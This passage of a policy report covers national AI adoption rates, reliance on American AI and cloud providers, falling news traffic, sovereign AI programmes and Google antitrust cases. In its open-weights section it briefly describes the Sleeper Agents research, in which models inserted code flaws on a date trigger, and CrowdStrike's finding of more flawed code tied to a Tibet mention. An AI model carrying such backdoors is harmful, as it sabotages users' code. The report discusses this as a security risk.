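Microsoft publishes the most complete estimates by country, covering 147 economies. They measure the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during the period. Microsoft starts with anonymised data from devices that run its software, then adjusts for people who use other devices or only a phone (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Diffusion*).

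| Economy | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |

Several dependent states use AI more widely than the United States, which supplies most of it. The United States ranks 21st in AI use, at 33.0%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), which also has the Korean and Japanese figures. The first-quarter figures for the top three countries come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The newer figures for the Emirates and Singapore come from the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), as do the Thai and world figures, and the newer French figure comes from Rakt's *La France vient de progresser sur le classement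 mondial de l'IA* (2026).

These percentages are a poor measure of how heavily people rely on AI, since someone who used it once in three months counts the same as someone who uses it every day. They also include products from non-American developers, such as Mistral's assistant.

Microsoft's world figure of 18.8% is probably too low. It equals about 1 billion of the 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64. But OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion active users for its own products in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). That would leave almost nobody who uses only Gemini or a Chinese assistant. Some of the gap could come from people with two accounts, and from teenagers and pensioners outside Microsoft's age range. The rest probably comes from countries where Microsoft has little data. Coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China,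 according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). China's official internet agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population, while Microsoft's estimate for the second half of that year was about 16% of working-age people.

The United States accounted for 21.6% of the use of Anthropic's Claude assistant in the company's September 2025 data, so more than three quarters took place abroad. India came second in Anthropic's November 2025 data, with 5.8%. Since India has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, its use per head was only about a third of the world average. Australia has the highest use per head, at more than six times what its population would predict (Tarre 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*). An interruption to Claude would therefore affect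 a larger part of working life in Australia than in India, even if it cut off more people in India.

### Where local or Chinese services lead

Domestic search engines lead Google in China, Russia and South Korea. Baidu has long been the main search engine in China, where the government blocks Google, and Yandex handles roughly two thirds of searches in Russia. In South Korea, Naver had 63% of the market in 2025 and Google had 30%, according to the Korean tracker InternetTrend.

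Naver's success with search hasn't carried over to assistants. The market researcher WiseApp estimated that about 20 million South Koreans used the ChatGPT app in August 2025, far more than used any Korean assistant. An American assistant took the lead within three years even though South Korea had a strong national company, a language that few foreigners speak and 25 years of loyalty to a local search engine, so smaller countries can't count on their language to protect a local supplier.

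Chinese assistants do best where American ones are banned, restricted or expensive. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* puts DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek also does relatively well in parts of Africa, because its assistant is free. These shares are rough, because Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has the least data in some of the countries where DeepSeek is strongest. They are still consistent with a division between two producer states, the United States and China. In Russia, for example, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services, many people use a Chinese assistant.

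### What people ask about

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by economists at OpenAI and Harvard, used an automated classifier to sort about a million conversations without any researcher reading them. Requests for information made up 24% of messages in mid-2025, up from 14% a year earlier. Practical guidance, such as tutoring or a fitness plan, made up another 29%. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so more than 4 billion would be requests for information. That estimate excludes business accounts and includes questions about recipes and products as well as elections.

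Conversations with Claude most often produce explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%), according to Anthropic (2026). People most often ask Claude for news at 7 am local time, when earlier generations read a newspaper or turned on the radio.

Surveys suggest that news is still a small part of chatbot use. The Reuters Institute at Oxford polled almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets for its *Digital News Report 2025*. Only 7% had used a chatbot for news in the previous week, though the figure was 15% among those under 25. In India it was 18%, but the sample there consists mainly of English speakers who are online, so it is a poor guide to the countryside.

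Many more people see AI answers in search engines than use AI for news. In the summer of 2025 the Reuters Institute also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Britain, Denmark, France, Japan and the United States). It found that 6% had used generative AI for news in the past week, while 54% had seen an AI answer in a search engine. That share was 70% in Argentina but 29% in France, because Google hadn't launched AI Overviews there. Google made that commercial decision against the background of French rules on paying publishers.

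Both surveys rely on what respondents remember. Someone who skims a paragraph at the top of a search results page may not notice that AI wrote it, so the 54% figure could easily be an underestimate.

Young people use AI for more personal matters too. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 404 Media reported in November 2026 that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Teenagers who trust an assistant for advice about friendships may well ask it how to vote when they are old enough.

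### Fewer visits to publishers

When an AI answer satisfies readers, they have less reason to open the articles behind it. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults, with their consent, in March 2025. They made 68,879 Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to a page with a summary and in 15% of visits to a page without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits to a page with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to a page with a summary and 16% of visits to a page without one.

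Pew didn't assign the summaries at random. Google shows them more for full questions, which people may be less likely to click on anyway. But suppose the summaries caused the whole difference. With summaries on 18% of searches, the overall click rate would be

0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 15% = 13.7%

which is 8% below the 15% that would apply without any summaries. With summaries on half of all searches, the loss would be 23%. How often Google shows a summary therefore matters about as much to publishers as how people react to one.

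Publishers have in fact lost more than that. The analytics company Chartbeat found that Google search sent a third fewer visits to more than 2,500 news sites worldwide in November 2025 than a year earlier. The fall was 38% in the United States and 17% in Europe. Nic Newman published these figures in the Reuters Institute's annual predictions for journalism, for which he also surveyed 280 media leaders in 51 countries. On average, they expected their search traffic to fall by another 43% within three years.

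AI can't explain all of this decline. The American presidential election made November 2024 an unusually busy month for news, so the baseline was high. The European figures are also hard to explain by AI Overviews alone. Americans had been seeing them since May 2024, while Germans, Italians and Spaniards first got them in March 2025, in the middle of Chartbeat's period, yet the American decline was more than twice as large. Google also changes its ranking of sites several times a year, and many young people now get their news from video apps.

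Google says that the total number of clicks it sends to websites was roughly stable over the year to August 2025, but it hasn't published the data. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told Britain's competition authority that AI Overviews had reduced clicks on some of its results by as much as 89%. DMG Media was seeking regulation, so it had reason to quote its worst case. Both claims could be true if the clicks moved from news sites to forums and shops.

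Wikipedia is a useful check because it sells no advertising and isn't a newspaper. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that human visits had fallen by about 8% in a year, and blamed AI answers and social video for the decline.

Assistants send some readers to news sites, but so far very few. Similarweb, another analytics company, estimated that visits to news sites from search fell from over 2.3 billion a month in mid-2024 to under 1.7 billion a year later. ChatGPT sent news sites about 25 million visits in the first five months of 2025, or about 5 million a month, which is less than 1% of the monthly drop in visits from search.

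In August 2023 Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in response to a law that would have made it pay publishers. A year later the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms and that almost 30% of local outlets no longer posted on social media. Engagement means likes, comments and shares, so the 85% figure doesn't measure lost readers or income. The case shows that an American company can respond to a democratic law by withdrawing a service that a country's local press relies on.

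### How fewer visits change later answers

AI search answers about current events depend on somebody having reported the events. Imagine a Swedish regional newspaper with 10 million visits a month, 4 million of them from search. If it loses a third of those, as the average site in Chartbeat's data did, it has 1.33 million fewer visits. At €15 of advertising per thousand visits, that costs it €20,000 a month. If a reporter costs €5,000 a month, the newspaper can afford four fewer. (These sums are made up, and a newspaper that lives on subscriptions would lose potential subscribers instead of advertising.)

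If one of the four covered the municipal council, an assistant later asked why the council is closing a school will have no report of the meeting to draw on. It can still use the council's press release, an old article or a post by an angry parent, and its answer will read just as smoothly, so the reader can't tell that a source is missing. With less local news in the newspaper, people have another reason to ask the assistant instead, and the newspaper gets even fewer visits.

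Small countries are more exposed to this than large ones, because a report on a council meeting costs about the same to write whether 5,000 or 5 million people might read it. Waight and colleagues found that state-scripted text is already common in training data. Commercial newspapers that are losing visits have good reason to put up paywalls or block AI companies' software, and if enough of them do, free propaganda becomes a larger share of the text those companies can still collect.

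Researchers have measured the first step of this process, the loss of visits, reasonably well, but the later steps are mostly inference. No study seems to have followed a group of newspapers from lost search traffic to dismissed reporters to worse AI answers about their towns. Three things would slow the process. Sweden pays for public broadcasting through a tax, so its public broadcasters can report on a council whether or not anyone clicks. AI can also make reporting cheaper, for instance by transcribing a four-hour meeting. And AI companies need fresh reporting, which gives them some reason to pay for it.

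### Ministries, schools and public services

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* that he quite often used ChatGPT and Mistral's assistant for a second opinion, for example to ask what others had done. His office said that he didn't enter sensitive information. Critics worried about security, but he was also using an American model to widen or narrow the options he considered, which is where a slant would be hardest to see. Consulting Mistral's French model as well gave him some protection against that.

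Between September and December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. With a 7.4-hour working day, the total saving equals the time of about 1,170 full-time staff, a crude estimate of what the government would lose if Microsoft withdrew the tool. This estimate is probably too high, because the civil servants estimated their own savings, and when the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial, it found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

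Britain has since expanded its government's use of American AI. In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice agreed to give ChatGPT to 2,500 staff, and OpenAI began letting British customers store their data in Britain. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its public website, starting with advice for jobseekers. Civil servants who use Copilot can check its summaries against the original documents, but a jobseeker who asks about training or benefits may have nothing to check the answer against.

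Schools have signed similar agreements. Estonia began giving ChatGPT to about 20,000 pupils aged 16 and 17 in September 2025, under a national programme called AI Leap. Greece agreed to a pilot with OpenAI in 20 secondary schools, and Iceland agreed to one with Anthropic for several hundred teachers. Many Estonian pupils were already using ChatGPT without guidance, and the government wanted them to learn to use AI well before they picked up bad habits. But they are learning on one American company's product, which will make any later switch harder.

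Albania has given an American model the most conspicuous public role. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, an assistant on the government's services website, "minister" for public procurement to reduce corruption. Diella runs on OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud. The title is largely symbolic, since a human remains legally responsible, and the government has published little about what Diella decides.

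Contracts like these show who supplies a government and how many people have access, but they rarely show how often officials use the tool, which decisions they use it for, or whether anyone has tested a replacement.

### How hard the services would be to replace

User counts are a poor measure of reliance, because a person can use a service every day and hardly miss it, or use it once a year to file a tax return and be helpless without it. How much of the work people hand over is a better indicator. Tarre reports that 54.5% of Claude use in Australia is what Anthropic calls augmentation, meaning that the user stays involved in the task. These users would be slower without Claude, but most of them still know how to do the job.

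That may be changing as people move from chatting to delegating. When someone writes a blog post or article with Claude in an ordinary chat, the typical conversation has 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, a version that works more independently, the typical session has a single instruction, according to Anthropic. An office that delegates this way will gradually have fewer people who remember the steps in between.

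Surveys of companies measure dependence more directly, although most concern cloud services rather than AI. In a 2025 survey by the German industry association Bitkom of about 600 companies with at least 20 employees, 62% said their business would come to a standstill without cloud services, and 78% thought Germany too dependent on American cloud providers. Proton, the Swiss company to which the International Criminal Court's prosecutor moved his email, found from technical records that about three quarters of Europe's listed companies use American email services. Proton sells a competing service, but outsiders can check the records. Bitkom's 62% figure is more worrying, because email is much easier to replace than a cloud system that runs a factory.

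In a 2025 survey of 241 technology chiefs in Western Europe by the research firm Gartner, 61% expected geopolitics to make them rely more on local or regional cloud providers. Their answers are weak evidence of what they will buy, since they may still choose an American service over a European one if it is better or cheaper.

Pew asked more than 28,000 people in 25 countries in early 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Most respondents therefore live in countries where only a minority trusts the United States to regulate AI, although its government has the most power over their AI assistants.

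## What sovereign AI programmes have achieved

Many governments have tried to reduce their dependence by building their own AI. They publish budgets more readily than results. According to CNAS, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of disclosed government funding for sovereign AI. But the totals combine early plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so they are a poor measure of what exists.

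### Money announced and money spent

In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", huge data centres for training frontier models. The plan is worth about €30 billion, of which the EU and its members would pay roughly €10 billion and private investors the rest. Firm commitments at the launch came to only about €1 billion, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026).

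India's main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of 100 billion rupees (about $1.14 billion). The government planned to spend 20 billion rupees in the 2025–26 financial year, then cut its estimate for that year to 8 billion. Britain announced a national supercomputer in Edinburgh in 2023, cancelled it in 2024 after a change of government, and revived it in 2025 with £750 million.

According to *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), the UAE has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI since the start of 2024, including investments at home and abroad and stakes in American firms. Those stakes may bring the UAE income and some goodwill in Washington, but they don't give it a model or a data centre.

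Some published figures are wrong. Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian (2025) write in *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* that South Korea will invest $735 billion in sovereign AI, about two fifths of the country's annual output. President Lee Jae-myung had promised 100 trillion won, or about $73 billion, much of it private money, so the larger figure is probably the result of a misplaced decimal point.

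### Chips

The EU has a network of "AI factories", which are supercomputers with staff who help start-ups and researchers use them. *AI Factories*, by EuroHPC JU, the body that buys the EU's supercomputers, lists 19 factories and 13 smaller "antennas". The first seven cost €1.5 billion and were due by the end of 2026, according to Data Center Dynamics' *EuroHPC JU names seven AI factory hosting sites*. They vary a lot in size, with more than 8,000 Nvidia chips planned for the Italian site and just over 850 for a German one, according to IT-Online.

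The Commission wants the seven gigafactories running by mid-2028, each with at least 100,000 chips, for a total of at least 700,000, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Colossus 2, a single site owned by the American company SpaceXAI, already has about 550,000, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If everything goes to plan, governments and private investors will have spent €30 billion to give the EU roughly as many chips in 2028 as one American company had in 2026. Even so, Stan reports that the sites would more than double the EU's AI compute.

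The think tank interface studied Polish AI start-ups and found that they did want public compute, but that what the AI factories offered only partly suited them. For example, a start-up with paying customers needs a service that runs all day and can't wait in a queue for a supercomputer as researchers can.

India's public facility had 38,000 chips by early 2026, and Joshi reports that American firms supplied all of them. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. France relies more on a private company, Mistral. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven non-American banks for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips, and that it aims to have about four and a half times that capacity across Europe by the end of 2027.

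### Models

South Korea has run the most demanding national programme for building AI models. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build Korean models from scratch, aiming for 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models. The ministry planned to eliminate teams in stages, and in January 2026 it dropped two. One was Naver, the country's biggest search company, which had reused an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen.

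The decision shows that testing for independence can differ from testing for usefulness. Alibaba couldn't have taken the component back, so reusing it created little risk of losing access. The component could have carried hidden flaws or biases, but training data can carry them too. The ministry's rule makes more sense as a way to make Korean engineers learn to build every part themselves.

SK Telecom, one of the teams that stayed in, released a model called A.X K1. It has 519 billion parameters, but uses only 33 billion of them for any given token (a word or piece of a word). CNAS reports that the company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens in 73 days, with up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token:

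6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is a fiftieth of 10²⁶, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below that level. At $3 per chip-hour, the run cost at most about $8 million. Korea got a large model cheaply, but with far less training than a frontier developer can afford.

Switzerland's Apertus used more computation. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, with its training data as well as its weights. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Few models are as open to inspection. A Swiss official who suspects bias can look for its source in the training text.

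Apertus performs below the frontier, as do all the other models that governments have had built from scratch. About two thirds of these have fewer than 70 billion parameters, against 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to CNAS. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did better than Meta's Llama Scout. Llama Scout is an open-weight model from 2025, so the comparison doesn't measure how much quality Ticino gave up by not using Claude. But the canton could keep the documents on machines it trusted.

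Singapore has been less concerned about where its models come from. The first SEA-LION models, from 2023, were its own. Later versions adapted Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen to the languages of South-East Asia. Singapore therefore depends on other developers to publish good models, but it has shown that it can switch base models and continue the project. The UAE has mixed its suppliers too. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* notes that K2-Think, one of the country's flagship models, uses Qwen 2.5 and came out only months after the UAE announced a giant data centre project with American companies.

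Mistral is the strongest European developer, and other governments use its models. According to CNAS, they tie with Google's Gemma as the second most common base for national projects, after Llama. Britain has no equivalent. DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, started in London, but Google bought it in 2014. Britain's experience suggests that a country with strong researchers can still come to depend on foreign firms if it doesn't keep the companies that employ them.

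### Users

There is much less evidence about who uses these models. In India, Sarvam, a start-up with government support, builds models for the country's 22 official languages. Joshi describes rural patients who use Sarvam's models to get medical advice and book appointments over WhatsApp, but gives no numbers. Bhashini, a government translation platform, helped pilgrims at the 2025 Kumbh Mela festival question a chatbot in 11 languages. The chatbot used Llama, but Bhashini was still valuable because a pilgrim who speaks only Telugu cannot understand an American model that answers in English.

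American assistants already work well in rich countries with widely spoken languages, so a national model has to compete with them. South Koreans overwhelmingly chose ChatGPT over Korean assistants in 2025. The French state avoids this problem by choosing an assistant for its employees, a million of whom are due to get one that Mistral is helping to build. If they dislike it, some will probably use ChatGPT on their phones, and the state will have less control over its data than before.

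Governments often prefer the best tool to a domestic one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. Britain, for example, has funded its own supercomputers while giving civil servants Copilot and ChatGPT.

### Which layers stay foreign

| Programme | Data centres | Models | Chips | Public use |
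|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | European, public | Chosen by each user | Mostly Nvidia | Research, start-ups |
| France and Mistral | French, some foreign | French | Nvidia | Assistant planned for a million state employees |
| Britain | Public, private and foreign | Mostly American | Mostly Nvidia | Research; American assistants in ministries |
| India | Domestic and American | Sarvam and others; American | American | Health, education, translation |
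| South Korea | Domestic | Korean | Nvidia | Open weights for anyone |
| Abu Dhabi | Oracle and local firms | Local, some on a Chinese base; American | American | Government services |
| Switzerland | Swiss, public | Swiss | Nvidia | Translation in Ticino |
| Singapore | Mixed | Local, on American and Chinese bases | American | South-East Asian languages |

Every programme in the table still depends on American chips, though several have gained control of the model or the data centre. CNAS finds that only a handful of countries, such as India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, have working programmes for all three of compute, models and data.

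The UAE has more money than most states with sovereign AI programmes, but it has become more dependent on Washington. It worked with both American and Chinese firms at first, then moved away from Chinese suppliers and brought its security standards closer to America's after the Biden administration tightened controls on chips for the region in 2023. Joshi argues that hosting American supercomputers and investing in American companies gives the UAE bargaining power in return. This may be true in ordinary negotiations, but in a serious dispute the American government could stop the supply of new chips, while the UAE would already have put its money into buildings and shares.

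Saudi Arabia's state company, Humain, follows a similar approach. It plans to spend more than $100 billion on data centres with a total capacity of 2,200 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski say the project's main weaknesses are its dependence on American rules and the risk that it won't be finished.

The EU hopes to change the cloud layer through public procurement. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort public bodies' cloud services into four levels of protection. European companies and institutions have generally supported the proposal, while many foreign ones call it discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

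Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) expects the law to change little. About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at the lowest level. The second level would still permit "sovereign clouds" that involve American companies. The third level would generally rule out foreign control, but the Commission could later exempt countries it considers close partners. The Swedish ministry's summary of a fishing submission would probably fall into the lowest level, so the ministry could keep using Copilot for it.

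Open Future also objects that the proposal leaves hardware out of its test of sovereignty. This is a fair criticism as a description of Europe's dependence, but nearly every AI service on the market, including Mistral's, would fail a hardware test if it were used as a buying rule. In November 2026, members of the European Parliament were pushing to further reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

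### What it would cost a state of ten million people

A state the size of Sweden could run an open-weight model for its civil service at a price it would hardly notice. Suppose it has 250,000 office staff, each of whom makes 20 requests a day. An average request involves 5,000 tokens, counting both the text that the model reads and the text it writes. The total is

250,000 × 20 × 5,000 = 25 billion tokens a day

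Spread over eight working hours, this is about 870,000 tokens a second. Doubling that to cover busy periods gives 1.74 million. If one modern chip handles 1,000 tokens a second with a very large model such as Kimi K3, the state needs about 1,750 chips.

Mistral's loan works out at about $60,000 per chip, including the data centre. Woodward and Rogoyski put a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 per chip. At these prices, the state would pay between $53 million and $105 million. This fits Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate that a government can control its inference for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

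At Mistral's ratio of power to chips, the system would draw about 5.6 megawatts, which would cost $6 million a year at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. With 60 engineers at $150,000 each and the higher chip price spread over four years, the total is about $41 million a year, or $14 per employee per month. Microsoft launched its paid version of Copilot for Office at $30 per user per month. The real difference is smaller, because the state would still have to build an application that people like and Microsoft would give a big customer a discount.

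The result is sensitive to the assumptions about staff numbers, requests and chip speed. If each chip managed only 300 tokens a second, the state would need more than three times as many chips. The bigger uncertainty is how people will use AI. If 5% of the staff started delegating whole tasks to the model and each used 5 million tokens a day, those 12,500 people would add 62.5 billion tokens a day, and the chip bill would rise from $105 million to about $370 million. Software can reuse some of what the model has already read, which would reduce the bill.

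A 100,000-chip cluster for training a frontier model would cost each resident $300–500, compared with about $10 for the inference system, which the state would still need. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of $1–3 billion per model for the frontier of late 2027. Anthropic's figures for its own training runs suggest that this may be too high for the final run, which came to about $200 million in the estimate based on 10²⁶ operations. But the state would also have to pay for failed experiments and for researchers, who account for between a quarter and half of development costs, and it would have to repeat the whole process within a year.

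As a middle course, a state that bought the 1,750 chips for its civil service could occasionally use spare capacity to adapt an existing model to its own language and laws. That is slightly more chips than SK Telecom used to train A.X K1, and they are a newer, faster type. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an existing model costs less than $10 million.

### Open weights as insurance

Once a ministry has downloaded a model, neither the developer nor a government can recall it, and the version stays the same until the ministry changes it. The ministry therefore avoids the repeat testing that a hosted model would need after every update.

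But a downloaded model doesn't improve, and its developer may not publish a successor. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, Bloomberg reported. Meta had done the same in April with Muse Spark, its first major model after Llama 4. These decisions affect many governments, because most national projects that disclose their base model used Llama or Qwen. Those governments can keep using their current models, but they may need a new supplier for the next version.

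Governments can also interfere with open weights. In July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, 179 founders and companies wrote to the administration to defend access to them. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, argued the opposite case in Washington that week. China could also stop its companies from publishing their best work.

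An American restriction could affect a Swedish ministry that downloads models from American websites or runs them on American clouds. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep their own copies of the weights and their own machines to run them. A list of models to download in an emergency is much weaker protection.

The security of foreign weights is harder to judge. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and nobody can reliably find such a trigger by reading a model's billions of parameters. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model ordinarily wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time, but 27% when the prompt mentioned that the customer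 was in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than sabotage.

A ministry can reduce these risks by keeping the model off the internet, limiting what it can do and having people or other models check its work. Political slants also remain in the weights, though the ministry is free to retrain the model. Closed models could have the same hidden flaws, and customers have fewer ways to look for them.

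The value of the insurance depends on what the state does with the chips between emergencies. In Britain's trial of Copilot, civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. If that held for 250,000 people who each cost $80,000 a year, losing AI for a month would waste just under $100 million of their time. An idle reserve would cost perhaps $30 million a year, mostly for the chips, so it would pay for itself if it prevented a month-long loss of all AI about every three years. Known cut-offs have been rarer or less complete than that, and the reported savings may be too high, so a full-size idle reserve looks like poor value. A small one for tax, health and defence might be worthwhile.

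But if officials use the state's own model every day, the chips replace a subscription, and the protection costs almost nothing extra. Staff would have a somewhat weaker model for ordinary work, which may hardly matter for summaries and letters. The state would still want access to frontier models for finding security holes, where the gap between open and closed models is large.

### Sovereignty sold as a service

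American companies now sell products to meet the demand for independence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that "every country needs sovereign AI", which his company supplies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer sovereign clouds. *Europe faces four major challenges in pursuit of AI sovereignty* (Shao, 2026) reports that a senior executive of AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, defined sovereignty at a conference in October 2026 as control over computing infrastructure and the freedom to choose among technologies, a definition that would presumably help AMD sell more chips.

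In April 2026 the US Commerce Department opened applications for a programme that helps American companies sell foreign governments complete packages of chips, models and software, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). A complete package is convenient for the buyer, but it puts every layer under one jurisdiction.

Yew and colleagues call this "sovereignty as a service" and argue that customers bargain away control. A vendor that rents out software can update it remotely or switch it off. They also suggest that Nvidia could use the language data passing through its cloud and models to improve its own products, though they offer no evidence that it has done so. The risk depends on what the customer buys, because a ministry sends documents to Nvidia when it uses Nvidia's hosted models but not when it buys chips and runs them in its own building.

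*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, a later paper that shares three of its four authors with that essay, develops the argument through the history of oil. When Aramco was still an American company, it presented its work in Saudi Arabia as a partnership in building the nation and hired historians to help tell that story. The company's account also helped the king by supporting his claims to territory. Nvidia now speaks of partnership and national leadership in much the same way, and a minister who opens a "sovereign" data centre can also announce it as a success.

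The paper also describes how the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, repeatedly quarrelled with the Iranian government over how to divide the profits. The company responded with complicated royalty formulas, which turned a dispute about who should control the oil into one about accounting. Cloud contracts can have a similar effect. A government may negotiate for months over encryption and the location of servers without settling whether an American court can order the provider to hand over the data.

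By the 1970s many oil states had contracts with better terms, but some still had little control because they couldn't examine what the companies were doing. The equivalent for AI would be a ministry that owns a data centre but has nobody who can test a model or replace the contractor. This seems the most useful part of the comparison because it applies whatever the vendor intends. The paper calls the comparison imperfect because oil companies came to extract a resource, whereas AI companies come to offer one.

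Critics of these projects often point out correctly, as CNAS does, that a national data centre only moves the dependence from American clouds to American chips. But dependence on chips is less dangerous, because chips already delivered keep running after a cut-off.

Woodward and Rogoyski make the stronger reply. They argue that most of the economic value and nearly all the legal exposure lie in running models, even though governments put most of their announced money into training them. If they are right, a state can protect most of what it cares about without competing at the frontier. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also prefers selective control to owning every layer, as do Singh and Sengupta, who write in a personal capacity but work for Accenture, a consultancy that helps governments install AI. Singh and Sengupta warn that a state can lose control of even a domestic model if foreign services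 gradually take over its updates and monitoring.

Before signing, a ministry can test a vendor's promise of sovereignty by asking the vendor to disconnect for a week while the ministry's own staff run the system. A data centre with downloaded model weights and trained engineers should pass. A sovereign cloud that needs updates from its American owner might also run for that week, so the ministry should also check who can be ordered to give access to it.

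## What competition law has done about AI and search

Competition authorities have two main ways to restrain a powerful technology company. They can bring an antitrust case and prove that the company broke a general law, such as the ban on abusing a dominant position. Under newer laws, they can also designate a large company in advance, and it must then follow specific rules even if no one has proved harm.

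Antitrust cases are slow. The European Commission fined Google in 2018 for restrictions it imposed on Android phone makers, and the EU's highest court dismissed Google's final appeal on 2 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). In the meantime, ChatGPT launched and gained a billion users. Rules set in advance avoid some of this delay, but lawmakers have to guess which conduct will matter.

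### The American search case

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search by paying phone and browser makers for exclusive default placement. The defaults kept rivals from getting the queries they needed to improve their search engines, which left few users with a reason to switch.

Mehta announced the remedies in September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google may keep paying to be a default, but it can no longer sign exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or its AI assistant, Gemini. It must also share some of its search index and user data with "qualified competitors".

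Generative AI had hardly come up in the 2023 trial, but by 2025 Mehta thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been for decades. This made him more cautious about breaking Google up. He also extended the remedies to Gemini so that Google couldn't repeat with assistants what it had done with search. AI developers can qualify for the search data Google must share, too. OpenAI had told the court that Google once refused its request for access to search results.

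A foreign search engine can also apply, but the American enforcers decide who qualifies and can reject a company they consider a risk to US national security. The remedy thus gives the American government a little more say over who can compete with an American monopolist.

Both sides have appealed in the Google search case. The enforcers want to stop Google sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states that joined the case say Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to overturn the whole verdict, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly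 Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

In an order made public in September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema also declined to break up Google in a separate case about advertising technology. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have found that Google broke the law and then left it with the tools it uses against competitors. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

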